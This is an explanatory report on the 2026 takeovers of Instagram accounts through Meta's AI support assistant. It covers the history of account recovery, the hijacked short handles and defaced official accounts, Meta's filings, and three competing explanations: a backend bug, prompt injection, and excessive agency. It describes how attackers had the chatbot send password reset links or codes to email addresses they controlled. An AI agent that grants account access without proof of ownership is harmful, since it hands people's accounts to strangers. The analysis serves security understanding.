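# The 2026 Instagram account takeovers through Meta's AI support assistant

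## Instagram account recovery and Meta's AI support assistant

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by getting an AI support tool to send password reset links to email addresses they controlled. The wider public learned of the takeovers on 1 June 2026 from 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta, which owns Instagram, later told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were potentially affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

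### How account recovery works

Account recovery lets a locked-out user regain an account without the usual password. The service accepts other proof instead, usually access to an email address or phone number that the owner supplied earlier. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the 239 popular services Li and colleagues examined in 2017 and 2019 worked this way. Instagram's ordinary route is similar. *Have a Hacked Instagram Account?*, a guide from the US non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center, tells users to tap "Forgot password" and have Instagram send a login link to their email address or phone number.

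Under the *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers from the security non-profit OWASP, the service generates a long random token, ties it to one account in its database and emails it inside a link. Whoever opens the link can choose a new password, and the token stops working once it has been used.

A password reset link is evidence of ownership only because of where the service sends it. The owner put that address on the account earlier, and presumably nobody else reads the mailbox, so a person who can open the message is very probably the owner. If the service instead sends the link to an address that the requester has just typed in, opening the message shows only that requesters can read their own mail. A better token does not prevent this, and neither does a strong old password, since the reset replaces it. Instagram usernames are public, so a stranger already has the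 only other thing the form asks for. Security therefore depends entirely on comparing the address in the request with the address on file.

Büttner and colleagues state as a general rule that recovery endangers the whole account if it requires weaker proof than login does. By the same logic, the mailbox is a target. *Geographical Security Questions for Fallback Authentication* (2019) calls it "a single point of attack" because a thief who gets into one mailbox can reset the passwords of many other accounts.

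People also lose access to their email accounts. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on web authentication, gives the example of someone who lists a university or company address for recovery and later leaves. That person has a good reason to ask for a message at a different address, but to the service, the request looks just like a thief's.

NIST, the US standards institute, requires services that follow its identity guidelines to confirm a new recovery address with a code before relying on it. The code shows only that someone can read the new mailbox, not that they own the account, so it is useful only after the owner has given some other proof. NIST also requires services to notify the owner's existing contact addresses after every recovery, which gives the real owner a chance to object. A service may add its own recovery method, such as contact with a support agent, if it analyses the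 risk and documents the method.

Between October 2021 and March 2022, for example, Büttner and colleagues tested Google's account recovery by trying to recover test accounts from known and unknown browsers and internet addresses. In one test, the account had a phone number registered for extra security, and the researchers acted as a user who could no longer read the account's email. From a browser Google knew, they could enter a code from the phone and register a new email address. Google then waited 48 hours before sending the reset message to that address, and meanwhile notified the owner, who could stop the process. Google did not offer this option from an unknown browser.

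Büttner and colleagues call the technique risk-based account recovery. The service compares the device and location behind a request with the account's history and calculates a risk score. It allows the recovery if the score is low, asks extra questions if it is medium, and may block the request if it is high. A service that blocks too readily locks out its own users. The researchers also found the technique at LinkedIn and Amazon, but not at Dropbox or the games shop GOG, and they did not test Instagram.

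Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on the owner's phone. OWASP advises services not to log users in automatically after a password reset, but to send them through the normal login, where 2FA applies. Instagram asks 2FA users for a code when someone tries to log in from a device it does not recognise, so an attacker who has reset the password still needs the code. Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, that the attackers could log in after a reset if the account holder had not enabled 2FA.

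A password reset can still go through on an account with 2FA. According to a 10 June correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), attackers had also targeted 2FA-protected accounts with password resets. Büttner and colleagues point out that 2FA also raises the risk of a lockout when the owner loses the second proof, which sends more people into account recovery.

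### Some terms

Authentication is checking that a person is who they say they are. Authorization is checking that a person, or a program acting for them, is allowed to do a particular thing. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* stresses the distinction. For example, when a hotel guest who has lost a key card shows the night porter a passport, the porter authenticates the guest by comparing the photograph with the face. The porter then checks authorization by looking up whether the guest is staying in room 12 before making a new key for it. The second check is needed because a guest with a genuine passport can still ask for somebody else's room.

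An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. For example, a restaurant's chatbot is an agent if it can cancel a reservation in the booking system, but not if it can only recite the opening hours. An agent often has powers that the person chatting with it lacks, so it can become a "confused deputy", the security term for a program led into using its power for someone who should not have it.

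Prompt injection is text written to make a language model act against the intentions of the people who deployed it. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV, in white type on a white page, telling the employer's screening model to rank them first.

Meta's assistant counts as an agent under this definition. Meta also calls its automated customer service programs "agents", according to the New York Times report *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026). The figure in that headline includes accounts that the attackers did not get into.

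### Why Meta built the assistant

Meta had problems with user support well before it introduced an AI assistant. PetaPixel's *Instagram Launches New Way to Regain Access to Hacked Accounts* (2022) reports that in December 2022 Instagram opened Instagram.com/hacked, a page that took people who had lost their accounts through a series of questions. Complaints continued, and *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better* (Dissent, 2024) quotes a March 2024 letter in which 41 state attorneys general wrote to Meta about a "dramatic and persistent spike in complaints" over account takeovers. Their requests included more staff to answer those complaints, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General Moody Leads AGs Calling on Meta to Protect Users’ Accounts*.

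The following year, Meta announced mostly software. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), a post of 4 December, Meta admitted that support "hasn't always met expectations". It introduced a central support hub on Facebook and Instagram and said it was testing an AI support assistant for recovering accounts, updating settings and managing profiles. The test began on Facebook, and Meta was only "exploring" whether to bring the assistant to its other apps.

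In the same post, Meta said it had added an optional selfie video to verify identity during account recovery. It credited its changes with raising the relative success rate of hacked account recovery by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. It also claimed that its systems recognised a user's usual device and familiar locations "better than ever".

Engadget contrasted that last claim with the takeovers. The contrast is partly fair, because risk-based recovery is meant to catch requests that come from an unfamiliar device and involve a new email address. But Meta made the claim about its recovery process in general, not about the assistant. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta described a failed check on the email address and did not mention devices or locations, so it is unclear whether the exploited tool used those signals.

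Meta advertised the assistant's speed most plainly, saying that it typically answered in under five seconds, at any hour and in every language that the two apps support. Neither the December post nor its successor in March mentions saving money on support. Meta also had wider reasons to want the assistant to succeed. Isaac and Tan report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company's future depends on quickly putting AI first, and that Meta laid off thousands of employees to offset its AI spending. In early June 2026 it also introduced a "business agent" that other companies can use for customer service. Selling that agent would be awkward if Meta did not use AI to support its own users, though this is an inference and Meta has not said it.

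Meta continued to expand its use of AI for support after the attacks. In August 2026, it made an AI assistant the main support path for outside software developers as well (Lieberman, 2026, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support*). Developers had previously filed a ticket and waited.

Some people who had lost an Instagram account told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human. OWASP's guidance is that users must always have some way to recover an account, even if that means proving their identity to staff.

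### What Meta launched in March 2026

Meta launched the assistant generally on 19 March 2026, announcing it in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026). The assistant would be available on Facebook and Instagram wherever the Meta AI chatbot was, both in the phone apps and in the online Help Center. Meta presented it as a tool for resolving account problems "from start to finish" and promised users "a solution — not just a suggestion". Press reports quote a shorter version, "Solutions, not just suggestions", which is a heading on Meta's undated product page *Customer support*.

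Meta promised less for Instagram in its detailed descriptions of the assistant than in its slogan. According to the March post, the assistant could answer questions on both Facebook and Instagram, but it could take actions such as resetting a password "directly within Facebook and in the future, on Instagram". The product page likewise lists password resets, help with regaining an account and changes to contact information as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram".

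Both pages also describe a second rollout, in which Meta had begun offering the assistant to logged-out users who could not get into their Facebook or Instagram accounts, "starting with select cases" in the United States and Canada. Meta planned to add more countries and more kinds of access problems.

A logged-in user has already passed authentication, so when they ask the assistant to change their password, it is a routine request from someone the service has identified. The same request from a logged-out user is also a claim to own the account, which the service has to check.

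The March post also covered content enforcement, the work of finding and removing posts and accounts that break Meta's rules. Meta described early tests of a different AI system, which had prevented an account takeover by flagging the combination of a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits as a threat. Meta planned to deploy such systems "over the next few years", so the post is not evidence that one was protecting Instagram's recovery process that spring. Meta also promised that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions. Its examples were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, and did not include account recovery.

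### The names of the tool

Public documents use three names without explaining how they relate. The announcements call the product "Meta AI support assistant". In its letter to Nebraska, Meta called the exploited system "High Touch Support", or HTS, and described it as an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. The third name, "IG Forgot Password Chat", comes from internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw. It was an experiment that Meta staff agreed to pause while leaving all products on.

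Journalists have mostly treated these as the same thing. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* equates Meta's support chatbot with High Touch Support (HTS), and Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) identifies the paused experiment as the tool the attackers used. Both readings are plausible, because HTS did what the March post promised to logged-out users in select cases, and Meta told Nebraska that it had disabled HTS, which is consistent with pausing an experiment.

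According to the internal documents, "all other entrypoints" would stay available, and in the letter Meta promised to fix a check in "the Instagram recovery entry point". This suggests a single support system with several entry points, one of which Meta closed, but that is a guess based on wording. HTS is the safer name for what the attackers exploited, since Meta used it when describing the flaw. It may or may not be the same software as the assistant that Facebook and Instagram users can still open from their settings.

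## The account takeovers, from the first reports to Meta's filings

Attackers took over other people's accounts by asking the support tool to send a password reset link to an email address that was not on the account. The system sent the link, which let them into any account without two-factor authentication.

Meta gave this explanation of the takeovers in its letter of 5 June. Until then, almost everything the public knew came from hackers' posts, people who had lost accounts, and journalists trying to check what both groups said.

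### Talk on Telegram

The earliest known trace of the flaw is a set of discussions from March on the messaging app Telegram, which 404 Media found, according to Engadget. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) gives the same date. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that the flaw was several months old, citing Telegram messages that 404 Media had reviewed. All three reports rely on 404 Media, so they count as one piece of evidence.

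Meta also launched the assistant in March. Messages about a weakness do not prove that anyone had exploited it on a real account by then, and Meta dated the start of the breach to 17 April in its filings.

The method became much more widely known at the end of May. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), security journalist Brian Krebs's site, reports that word of it began to spread on several Telegram channels on 31 May. 404 Media wrote on 1 June that hackers and security researchers had been sharing videos and screenshots for several days. Both could be right if a smaller group had the videos first. MacRumors reports that takeovers increased during the short period when the method was public, but gives no figures.

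Pro-Iran hackers released one of the videos. KrebsOnSecurity found that the Telegram account that posted it also linked to screenshots of defaced Instagram accounts.

### The defaced accounts

One of those accounts belonged to John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, who is its most senior enlisted member. Task & Purpose, the military news site that broke the story, reported that the hackers had access for several hours on the evening of Sunday 31 May, and that their posts were gone by 1 a.m. Eastern time on Monday. Bentivegna's older posts seemed intact.

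The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and the Space Force had played a significant part in American operations, according to a CNN report published by CP24 as *Hackers breach senior U.S. Space Force official’s Instagram account* (2026). The hackers' posts supported Iran. C4ISRNET (2026), a defence news site, describes one image of Imam Ali, a revered figure in Islam, holding the sword Zulfiqar, and another of his son Husayn. The hackers also posted several stories, which disappear from Instagram after a day. One used the voice of "Hanoi Hannah", who broadcast North Vietnamese propaganda in English to American troops during the Vietnam War. Its caption translates roughly as "This is your fate if you get close to the Middle East." In a video that CNN reviewed, she tells American soldiers to "leave a sinking ship".

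Another story showed Ali Larijani, an Iranian security official killed in an Israeli airstrike in March, with a caption meaning "I set foot in America". The hackers also posted a picture of the *Game of Thrones* character Jon Snow with the name "Abu Al-Ahmar Army" in Arabic.

None of this identifies the hackers. C4ISRNET describes the captions as Arabic, while Task & Purpose calls one of them Farsi, so the language is weak evidence of where the hackers came from. A Space Force spokesperson confirmed the hack but would not say who was responsible or how long the hackers had access. Bentivegna warned people on Facebook that evening not to engage with messages or links from the Instagram account.

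On the same Sunday, the celebrity news site TMZ reported a hack of the Obama White House account, which had been idle since 2017. TheWrap's *Obama's Old White House Instagram Account Hacked* describes an AI-generated image posted with the caption "The White House is under Shiites' control." C4ISRNET reports that a similar caption appeared with a photograph of Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian officer killed in a 2020 US drone strike, and that the hackers posted the same image of Imam Ali to this account and to Bentivegna's. According to Isaac and Tan, other posts mocked President Trump.

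When Task & Purpose reported on Bentivegna's account, it did not know how the hackers had got in.

### The press reports of 1 June

On Monday 1 June, 404 Media published a possible explanation, based on what hackers said they had done and on the videos and screenshots they were sharing. The article said that the hackers' claims "coincide with" takeovers of the Obama White House account, Bentivegna's account and the account of the cosmetics retailer Sephora, but it did not say that the hackers had used Meta's chatbot on any of the three.

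Later coverage often dropped that caution. *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters analysis published in the Miami Herald, states outright that the breach let hackers seize all three.

According to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*, one video showed a verification code going to a public inbox, and TechCrunch, a technology news site, confirmed that the inbox had received it. A faked screen recording would not normally leave a matching message in a real inbox, so this confirmation made a hoax much less likely. But the check covered a single demonstration and could not show how many other attempts had succeeded or who the victims were.

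KrebsOnSecurity also published a report on 1 June. It described the pro-Iran hackers' video in some detail but wrote only that it "claimed to document" a simple exploit. Meta had not answered the site's questions about the video.

Meta first commented publicly in a one-sentence reply to a post on X about the takeovers. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, wrote, "This issue has been resolved and we are securing impacted accounts." He did not give a cause or the number of victims. 404 Media added the statement to its article after publication, according to an excerpt in Koebler (2026), *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"*. The same excerpt reports that several hacking channels on Telegram had already said the exploit no longer worked, which supports Stone's claim that Meta had changed something.

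The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that more users said on Tuesday 2 June that they had lost their accounts, and that members of the Telegram channels now claimed the exploit still worked. The users' complaints do not by themselves show that Meta's fix had failed, because someone who noticed a lost account on Tuesday may have lost it on Sunday.

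### A statement from January

Some coverage of the takeovers quotes a different statement from Meta, about an earlier incident. In it, the company says it fixed an issue that let "an external party" request password reset emails, and that nobody had breached its systems. Instagram posted the statement on X on 11 January 2026. Android Authority (2026) reproduces the post, and RNZ's *Ignore emails asking for password reset, Instagram warns* (2026) covered it the next day.

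In January, Instagram users received password reset emails they had not requested. Instagram told them their accounts were secure and they could ignore the emails. In the spring takeovers, the reset links went to the attackers, so owners could not protect their accounts by ignoring them.

The January post was a denial, so anyone who mistakes it for Meta's reply to the spring takeovers will think the company denied a breach that it reported to state authorities within days. Stone's sentence of 1 June is the one to quote as Meta's reply.

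### Owners of short handles

Most of the victims who spoke publicly were not officials or companies. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, first wrote on Threads that either Meta's account settings were glitching or someone was trying to hack the account. By 1 June, Wong was sure it was a hacking attempt. In a post quoted in GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot* (2026), Wong reported a password change "without my knowledge" and a series of reset attempts the day before.

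That fits the method in Meta's letter, but Wong could not see which tool had sent the link. Android Authority reports that Wong later described a second hack, of another account with a four-letter username, after Meta had announced its fix. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, also reported a problem with a five-letter handle.

Short handles attract thieves because only one account can hold each name. Traders call them "OG" usernames, and Instagram's earliest users claimed many of them. MacRumors lists the developer Albert Renshaw, who owned @albert, among the victims. The Next Web explains that stealing a short handle used to take more work. A thief had to trick the owner with a fake message, break into the owner's email, or bribe a phone company employee to move the owner's number to another SIM card.

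Hackers on the Telegram channels offered apparently stolen handles for sale, including common first names and country names. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, short usernames changed hands within minutes and reappeared for sale on Telegram. The article draws on ZachXBT and Dark Web Informer, two researchers who track cryptocurrency crime and underground markets. TechCrunch found that the sales continued after Meta announced its fix, according to The Next Web.

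The prices are much less certain:

- The Telegram account that released the pro-Iran video claimed that a number of hijacked handles had a resale value of more than half a million dollars. KrebsOnSecurity reported this as an allegation.
- A post on X that GB News quotes said that people were losing handles they had owned since 2010, "some worth hundreds of thousands".
- The Decoder reports that OG handles can fetch six-figure sums.
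- The Next Web describes the typical target as worth thousands.

These figures could all be roughly right, since a few very desirable names may be worth far more than the rest. But none comes from a documented sale. Sellers have a reason to quote high values, and a buyer ought to pay less for a stolen handle that Meta might take back. MacRumors quotes a security researcher who said, without giving an amount, that the Telegram channels had "made lots of $$$".

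The internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan saw are a better guide to how common this kind of theft was. They record that more than 3,500 accounts had their usernames taken over and changed. This fits thieves who wanted the name and cared little about the account's photographs and followers, although some of the changes may have been vandalism.

Isaac and Tan write that account thieves often sell the accounts to cryptocurrency promoters or political operatives, who use them to spread their own messages. They describe the market in general and do not trace any handle from this incident to a buyer.

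### The filings and the internal documents

Meta made its first detailed disclosures on Friday 5 June, in letters to state attorneys general. It told Nebraska's attorney general that 37 users in the state were potentially affected. Late that day it made a similar filing in Maine, first reported in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents, and gives 31 May as the date Meta discovered the breach.

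Stone had acknowledged an "issue" without describing it. In the filings, a Meta lawyer confirmed the takeover method, though she blamed a bug in separate code. Her confirmation meant that the hackers' videos were no longer the only evidence that the takeovers were real.

Meta says it found the flaw on the same day that word of it spread on Telegram and hackers defaced Bentivegna's account. Meta does not say what alerted it, but the timing suggests that the publicity did. If 404 Media's dating is right, people on Telegram had already been discussing the flaw for at least two months.

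The Nebraska letter and the Maine entry name no victims. But Isaac and Tan, drawing on the internal documents, reported in the New York Times on 9–10 June that the affected accounts included those of SimpliSafe, a home security company, and a senior Space Force official. The official is clearly Bentivegna, based on the description of the posts.

The evidence linking the support tool to Bentivegna's account and to SimpliSafe therefore comes from Meta's own records. The first reports had not named SimpliSafe. The evidence for Sephora is weaker. 404 Media and Reuters list the company, but Isaac and Tan do not mention it.

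On 12 June Meta followed with a notice to the users. *Notice of security incident* (2026) places the flaw's effects between 17 April and 31 May.

### The Obama White House account

Most outlets list the Obama White House account as a victim of the same method. According to The Next Web's report of 3 June, which draws on TechCrunch, Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that the hackers used this method. The Next Web does not quote Meta or give another explanation of how the hackers got in.

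The New York Times report does not clearly settle the matter against Meta. GigaLaw's short summary of it, *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, names the Obama account alongside SimpliSafe and the Space Force official as affected "according to internal Meta documents". The syndicated version of the article has almost the same sentence but leaves out the Obama account.

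GigaLaw also says that hackers discovered the bug in March, while the syndicated article says May in its text but March in a photo caption. The most likely explanation for both differences is that GigaLaw summarised an early version, and that the newspaper later corrected the text but overlooked the caption. If so, the newspaper probably removed the Obama account from the list on purpose, perhaps because the documents did not support including it. The revised article still opens with the hack of that account and then turns directly to the bug, so a reader could easily conclude that the bug led to the hack.

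The defacements happened on the same weekend and shared an image, and the Telegram account that published the video of the method also linked to screenshots of them. The same people, or people working together, therefore probably defaced both accounts. The evidence is weaker on how they got into each one, since hackers who have one method may well have others.

Meta had a reason to play down any part its tool played in the hacking of a former president's account. But only Meta is known to have the records that would show what happened, and it did not dispute the method in Bentivegna's case, at least in the reports that mention its objection. The public evidence shows that hackers took over the Obama White House account, but it doesn't prove that they used the support tool.

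## Three explanations of what failed

Explanations differ on which part of the system failed when Instagram let strangers reset the passwords of accounts they did not own. Meta blames a bug in code outside the chatbot. Some security researchers say the attackers manipulated the chatbot. Others think Meta's main mistake was giving a chatbot so much power over accounts.

What Meta has to repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the only fault was a missing check, Meta can restore the check and switch the tool back on. If the chatbot was too easy to manipulate or had too much power, restoring the check leaves much of the risk in place.

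### A bug in separate code

In its letter to Nebraska, Meta wrote that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in "a separate code path", meaning the instructions a program runs in a particular situation. The system should have compared the email address a person supplied with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of the bug, it sent the reset link even when the addresses differed.

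Andy Stone gave a shorter explanation to Isaac and Tan of the New York Times. "Some of our internal back-end checks failed," he said, but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". The back end is the part of a service that runs on the company's servers, out of the user's sight.

The best argument for Meta's view is that a support chatbot only has to work out what someone wants and pass the request on, while other code, with access to the account records, decides whether to grant it. A bank receptionist who carries a withdrawal slip to the cashier is not at fault if the cashier pays out without checking the signature. OWASP's security guidance *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* supports this division, telling developers to put authorization in the systems that carry out an action "rather than relying on an LLM to decide" (an LLM is a large language model). By that standard, Meta had the check in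 the right place, although it did not work.

There are also reasons to believe Meta's account of the mechanism. One of its lawyers gave that account in writing to state attorneys general, and a false statement could cause the company serious legal trouble. The repair Meta promised is also consistent with the account. The company said it would fix the check on email addresses before relaunching the tool, and it did not mention retraining the model or changing its instructions.

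But the letter is inconsistent about whether the bug was part of the tool. Meta first described a vulnerability "in" High Touch Support (HTS), then wrote that the tool itself had worked properly. It also wrote that it had removed the faulty code path from live use by disabling the tool, so the tool was evidently the way into that code, and perhaps the only way. Meta seems to have used "separate" to mean separate from the language model, but not from the product it offered to locked-out users.

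"Functioned as intended" also offers little reassurance, because Meta intended the tool to accept an email address from someone who had not logged in and to rely on other code to detect a wrong one.

### A manipulated chatbot

On 1 June, before Meta had named a cause, KrebsOnSecurity quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen. Goldin compared the chatbot to human support staff, whom thieves sometimes talk into giving them access to other people's accounts. Goldin thought chatbots were just as eager to help and just as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery, and expected many more attacks of this kind.

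Other experts used the term prompt injection, according to *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, a Reuters report in Inside Retail. The Decoder also calls the attack a prompt injection at its core. It says such attacks are hard to stop because a language model receives both harmless requests and malicious instructions as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The article compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website treats text typed by a visitor as a command to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with strict rules that separate data from commands, but a language model has no such clean separation.

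The security writer Bruce Schneier went furthest in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), arguing that the real problem was that LLM chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application". He thought Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but that there were many others and that "they cannot be blocked as a class".

Schneier published this on 4 June, the day before Meta's letter. The letter does not refute his argument, because it is mostly about future attacks. Many people will try to mislead a chatbot that handles account recovery, whatever went wrong in this case. How reliably a model can refuse them is a question for research on models in general.

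Manipulation, though, is a poor explanation of what happened that spring. A prompt injection has to make the model act against its developer's intentions, and there is little sign that the attackers did that. According to the press reports, they asked in plain words for the kind of help the tool was built to give.

An honest user who had lost access to an old mailbox might have typed almost the same message as a thief. The message contained no information about who owned the account, so even a system better at interpreting messages could not have told the two apart from the text alone. The system had to look up who owned the account or ask for proof.

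Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, made a similar point on the day the story broke, writing that the attack "hardly even qualifies as a prompt infection" (apparently a slip for "injection"). This objection is weaker against Goldin's comparison than against the term prompt injection, because a human support agent can also give an account away by failing to ask for proof, without falling for an elaborate story.

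The manipulation explanation could still be right, because Meta has not released the instructions it gave the model. If Meta told the chatbot to refuse any address that was not on the account, and a plain request was enough to get past that instruction, then the attackers did make the chatbot act against Meta's intentions. Meta's claim that the tool worked as intended suggests otherwise, but that is Meta's own description.

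### Too much power

Willison blamed the way Meta had connected the chatbot to its account systems, which let the chatbot "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". He advised against giving a support bot access that lets a single request take over an account.

Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) applies the idea of the confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. In it, Hardy, a computer systems architect, told what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

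Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions, and could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files there.

Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, so the operating system allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

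Hardy asks, "Who is to blame?" and then considers the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing in other directories would not work, because customers had good reasons to put files there. Making it refuse the billing file by name would not be enough either, because SYSX held other sensitive files and Tymshare might add more.

Hardy concludes that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. From then on, the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. A customer could supply just the name of a file, and the compiler would use the licence's authority to write to it.

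Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities". A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. To send debugging output to the billing file, a customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the customer would not have had.

The parallel with Instagram is close. A username is public, so typing one does not prove any right to the account. A password reset link works much like a capability, because it identifies one account and lets whoever holds it choose a new password. The support tool gave strangers reset links in exchange for usernames.

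But the parallel also shows a weakness in the argument that Meta gave the tool too much power. Tymshare's customers had some authority of their own, and the compiler could have limited itself to that. Someone locked out of Instagram has no authority that the service can recognise yet, so any recovery system, with or without AI, must be able to do things that the person using it cannot. Because recovery requires this power, the mistake has to be that the tool could use it without enough proof from the person asking.

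Critics disagree about where the ownership check was missing. Malwarebytes writes that the chatbot appears to have had permission to change accounts "without being taught how to verify" that it was dealing with the owner, which implies that the chatbot should have learned to verify ownership. The Decoder writes that the safeguard was missing from the path through which the AI could call other software, and Meta agrees in its letter.

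### Excessive agency

OWASP calls this kind of fault excessive agency. It defines this as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a language model, whatever made the model malfunction. The usual causes are excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things its job does not require. According to Meta, HTS was supposed to send reset links only to the address already on the account. It could have read that address from Instagram's records without letting the requester supply one. Asking for the address is somewhat useful, since a person who enters the right one shows a little knowledge of the account. But the requester can also enter a wrong address, which other code then has to catch.

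OWASP's examples of excessive permissions include a tool meant to serve one user that connects to the company's files through an account that can open every user's files. HTS was similar, since attackers used it to reset passwords on thousands of accounts. OWASP usually recommends running each action with only the rights of the user who requested it. That works well for users who have logged in, but a locked-out user has no such rights for the tool to use.

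Excessive autonomy means taking high-impact actions without independent approval. Resetting a password for someone who has not logged in is a high-impact action. Nothing in Meta's letter suggests that a person or a second system had to approve the reset.

The definition does not fit perfectly, however, because if the tool worked as intended, the model's output was neither unexpected nor manipulated. The model requested a reset link, as it was supposed to, and the code behind it failed to reject the request. On a strict reading, that is an ordinary authorization bug in a system behind a chatbot. Yet OWASP's defences against excessive agency also include "complete mediation", meaning that the systems behind a model should check every request it sends, and Meta's system did not do that properly.

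Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's list of risks, published in August 2026. OWASP (2026) said it had tested expert judgement against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement that excessive agency was the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record matched most clearly. Prompt injection stayed in first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record.

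That is some reason to suspect excessive power before prompt injection when an AI agent does damage, but it is only a general tendency and cannot show what happened inside Instagram.

### Whether the letter and the videos describe the same fault

Meta's letter and the hackers' videos appear to differ. In the letter, someone supplies an email address that does not belong to the account, and the system sends a reset link to it. In press descriptions of the videos, the attacker asks the chatbot to link a new email address to the account, the system sends a code to that address, and the attacker enters the code. A password reset follows.

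Even the press descriptions differ on the last step. Daring Fireball's *Hackers Stole Instagram Accounts Simply by Asking Meta AI* (2026) quotes 404 Media's report that the attacker then received a password reset email, which agrees with the letter. Schneier quotes TechCrunch's slightly different report that a reset button appeared in the chat. There may have been more than one video, or Meta may have changed the tool between recordings.

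The code is easy to reconcile with Meta's letter. It proved only that the attacker could read mail sent to the new address, but the system seems to have accepted it in place of proof of ownership. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* likewise describes a chatbot that treated whoever was typing as the owner without checking. Meta may have left the code out of its letter because the code didn't show who owned the account.

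If the system added the attacker's address to the account before it sent the reset link, a check that compared the link's destination with the addresses on file would have found a match. The fault would then lie in the earlier step that let a stranger add an address, and Meta would have been wrong to describe the destination as an "unassociated email".

Alternatively, the system may have sent the code and the link to the address without ever adding it to the account. In that case, Meta's description is accurate, and "linking" was only what the attackers asked for.

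The second version is more likely. The reports that the chatbot added or swapped addresses seem to depend on recordings of chats and on what hackers said about them. A recording shows what the attacker typed and what appeared on the screen, but it cannot show what changed in Instagram's database. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer and has sources inside Meta, also disputes those reports. According to *Az AI-nak köszönheti a Meta a valaha volt legégőbb security bugját*, an article on the Hungarian technology site HWSW, he says that nobody needed to change the email address because the attackers could just ask for a new password.

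In both versions, the system relied on an address from a stranger who had not yet shown any connection to the account. The letter and the videos could therefore describe the same fault, seen from the company's side and from the attacker's. The difference still matters for the repair, because if the tool could add addresses, Meta's new check would have to compare the supplied address with the addresses that were on the account before the conversation began.

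### Whether a web form would have failed too

One way to test the explanations is to imagine that Meta had connected the same faulty code to a plain web page instead of a chatbot. The page would have one box for a username, another for an email address and a button to request a reset link.

If Meta's explanation is right, the form would have given away accounts just as the chatbot did, because code that fails to compare two addresses will fail whichever program calls it. Those who blame excessive power should expect the same result, since the form would have had the same power. But if the attackers succeeded by manipulating a language model, the form should have been safe, because it follows fixed rules and can't be persuaded to break them.

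Given the facts in Meta's letter, the form would have failed. If a chatbot accepted every false claim but was connected to code that did compare the addresses, the code would reject the thief's address and the owner would keep the account. The attackers therefore needed the address check to be missing, because persuading the chatbot would not have been enough.

The manipulation explanation also implies that the chatbot refused some requests and granted others after a change of wording. Meta has not said how many requests it refused, if any. By Isaac and Tan's figures, the attackers got into about 20,000 of the 34,000 affected accounts. Two-factor authentication, which Meta wrote kept attackers out after a reset, probably explains most of that gap, rather than refusals by the chatbot.

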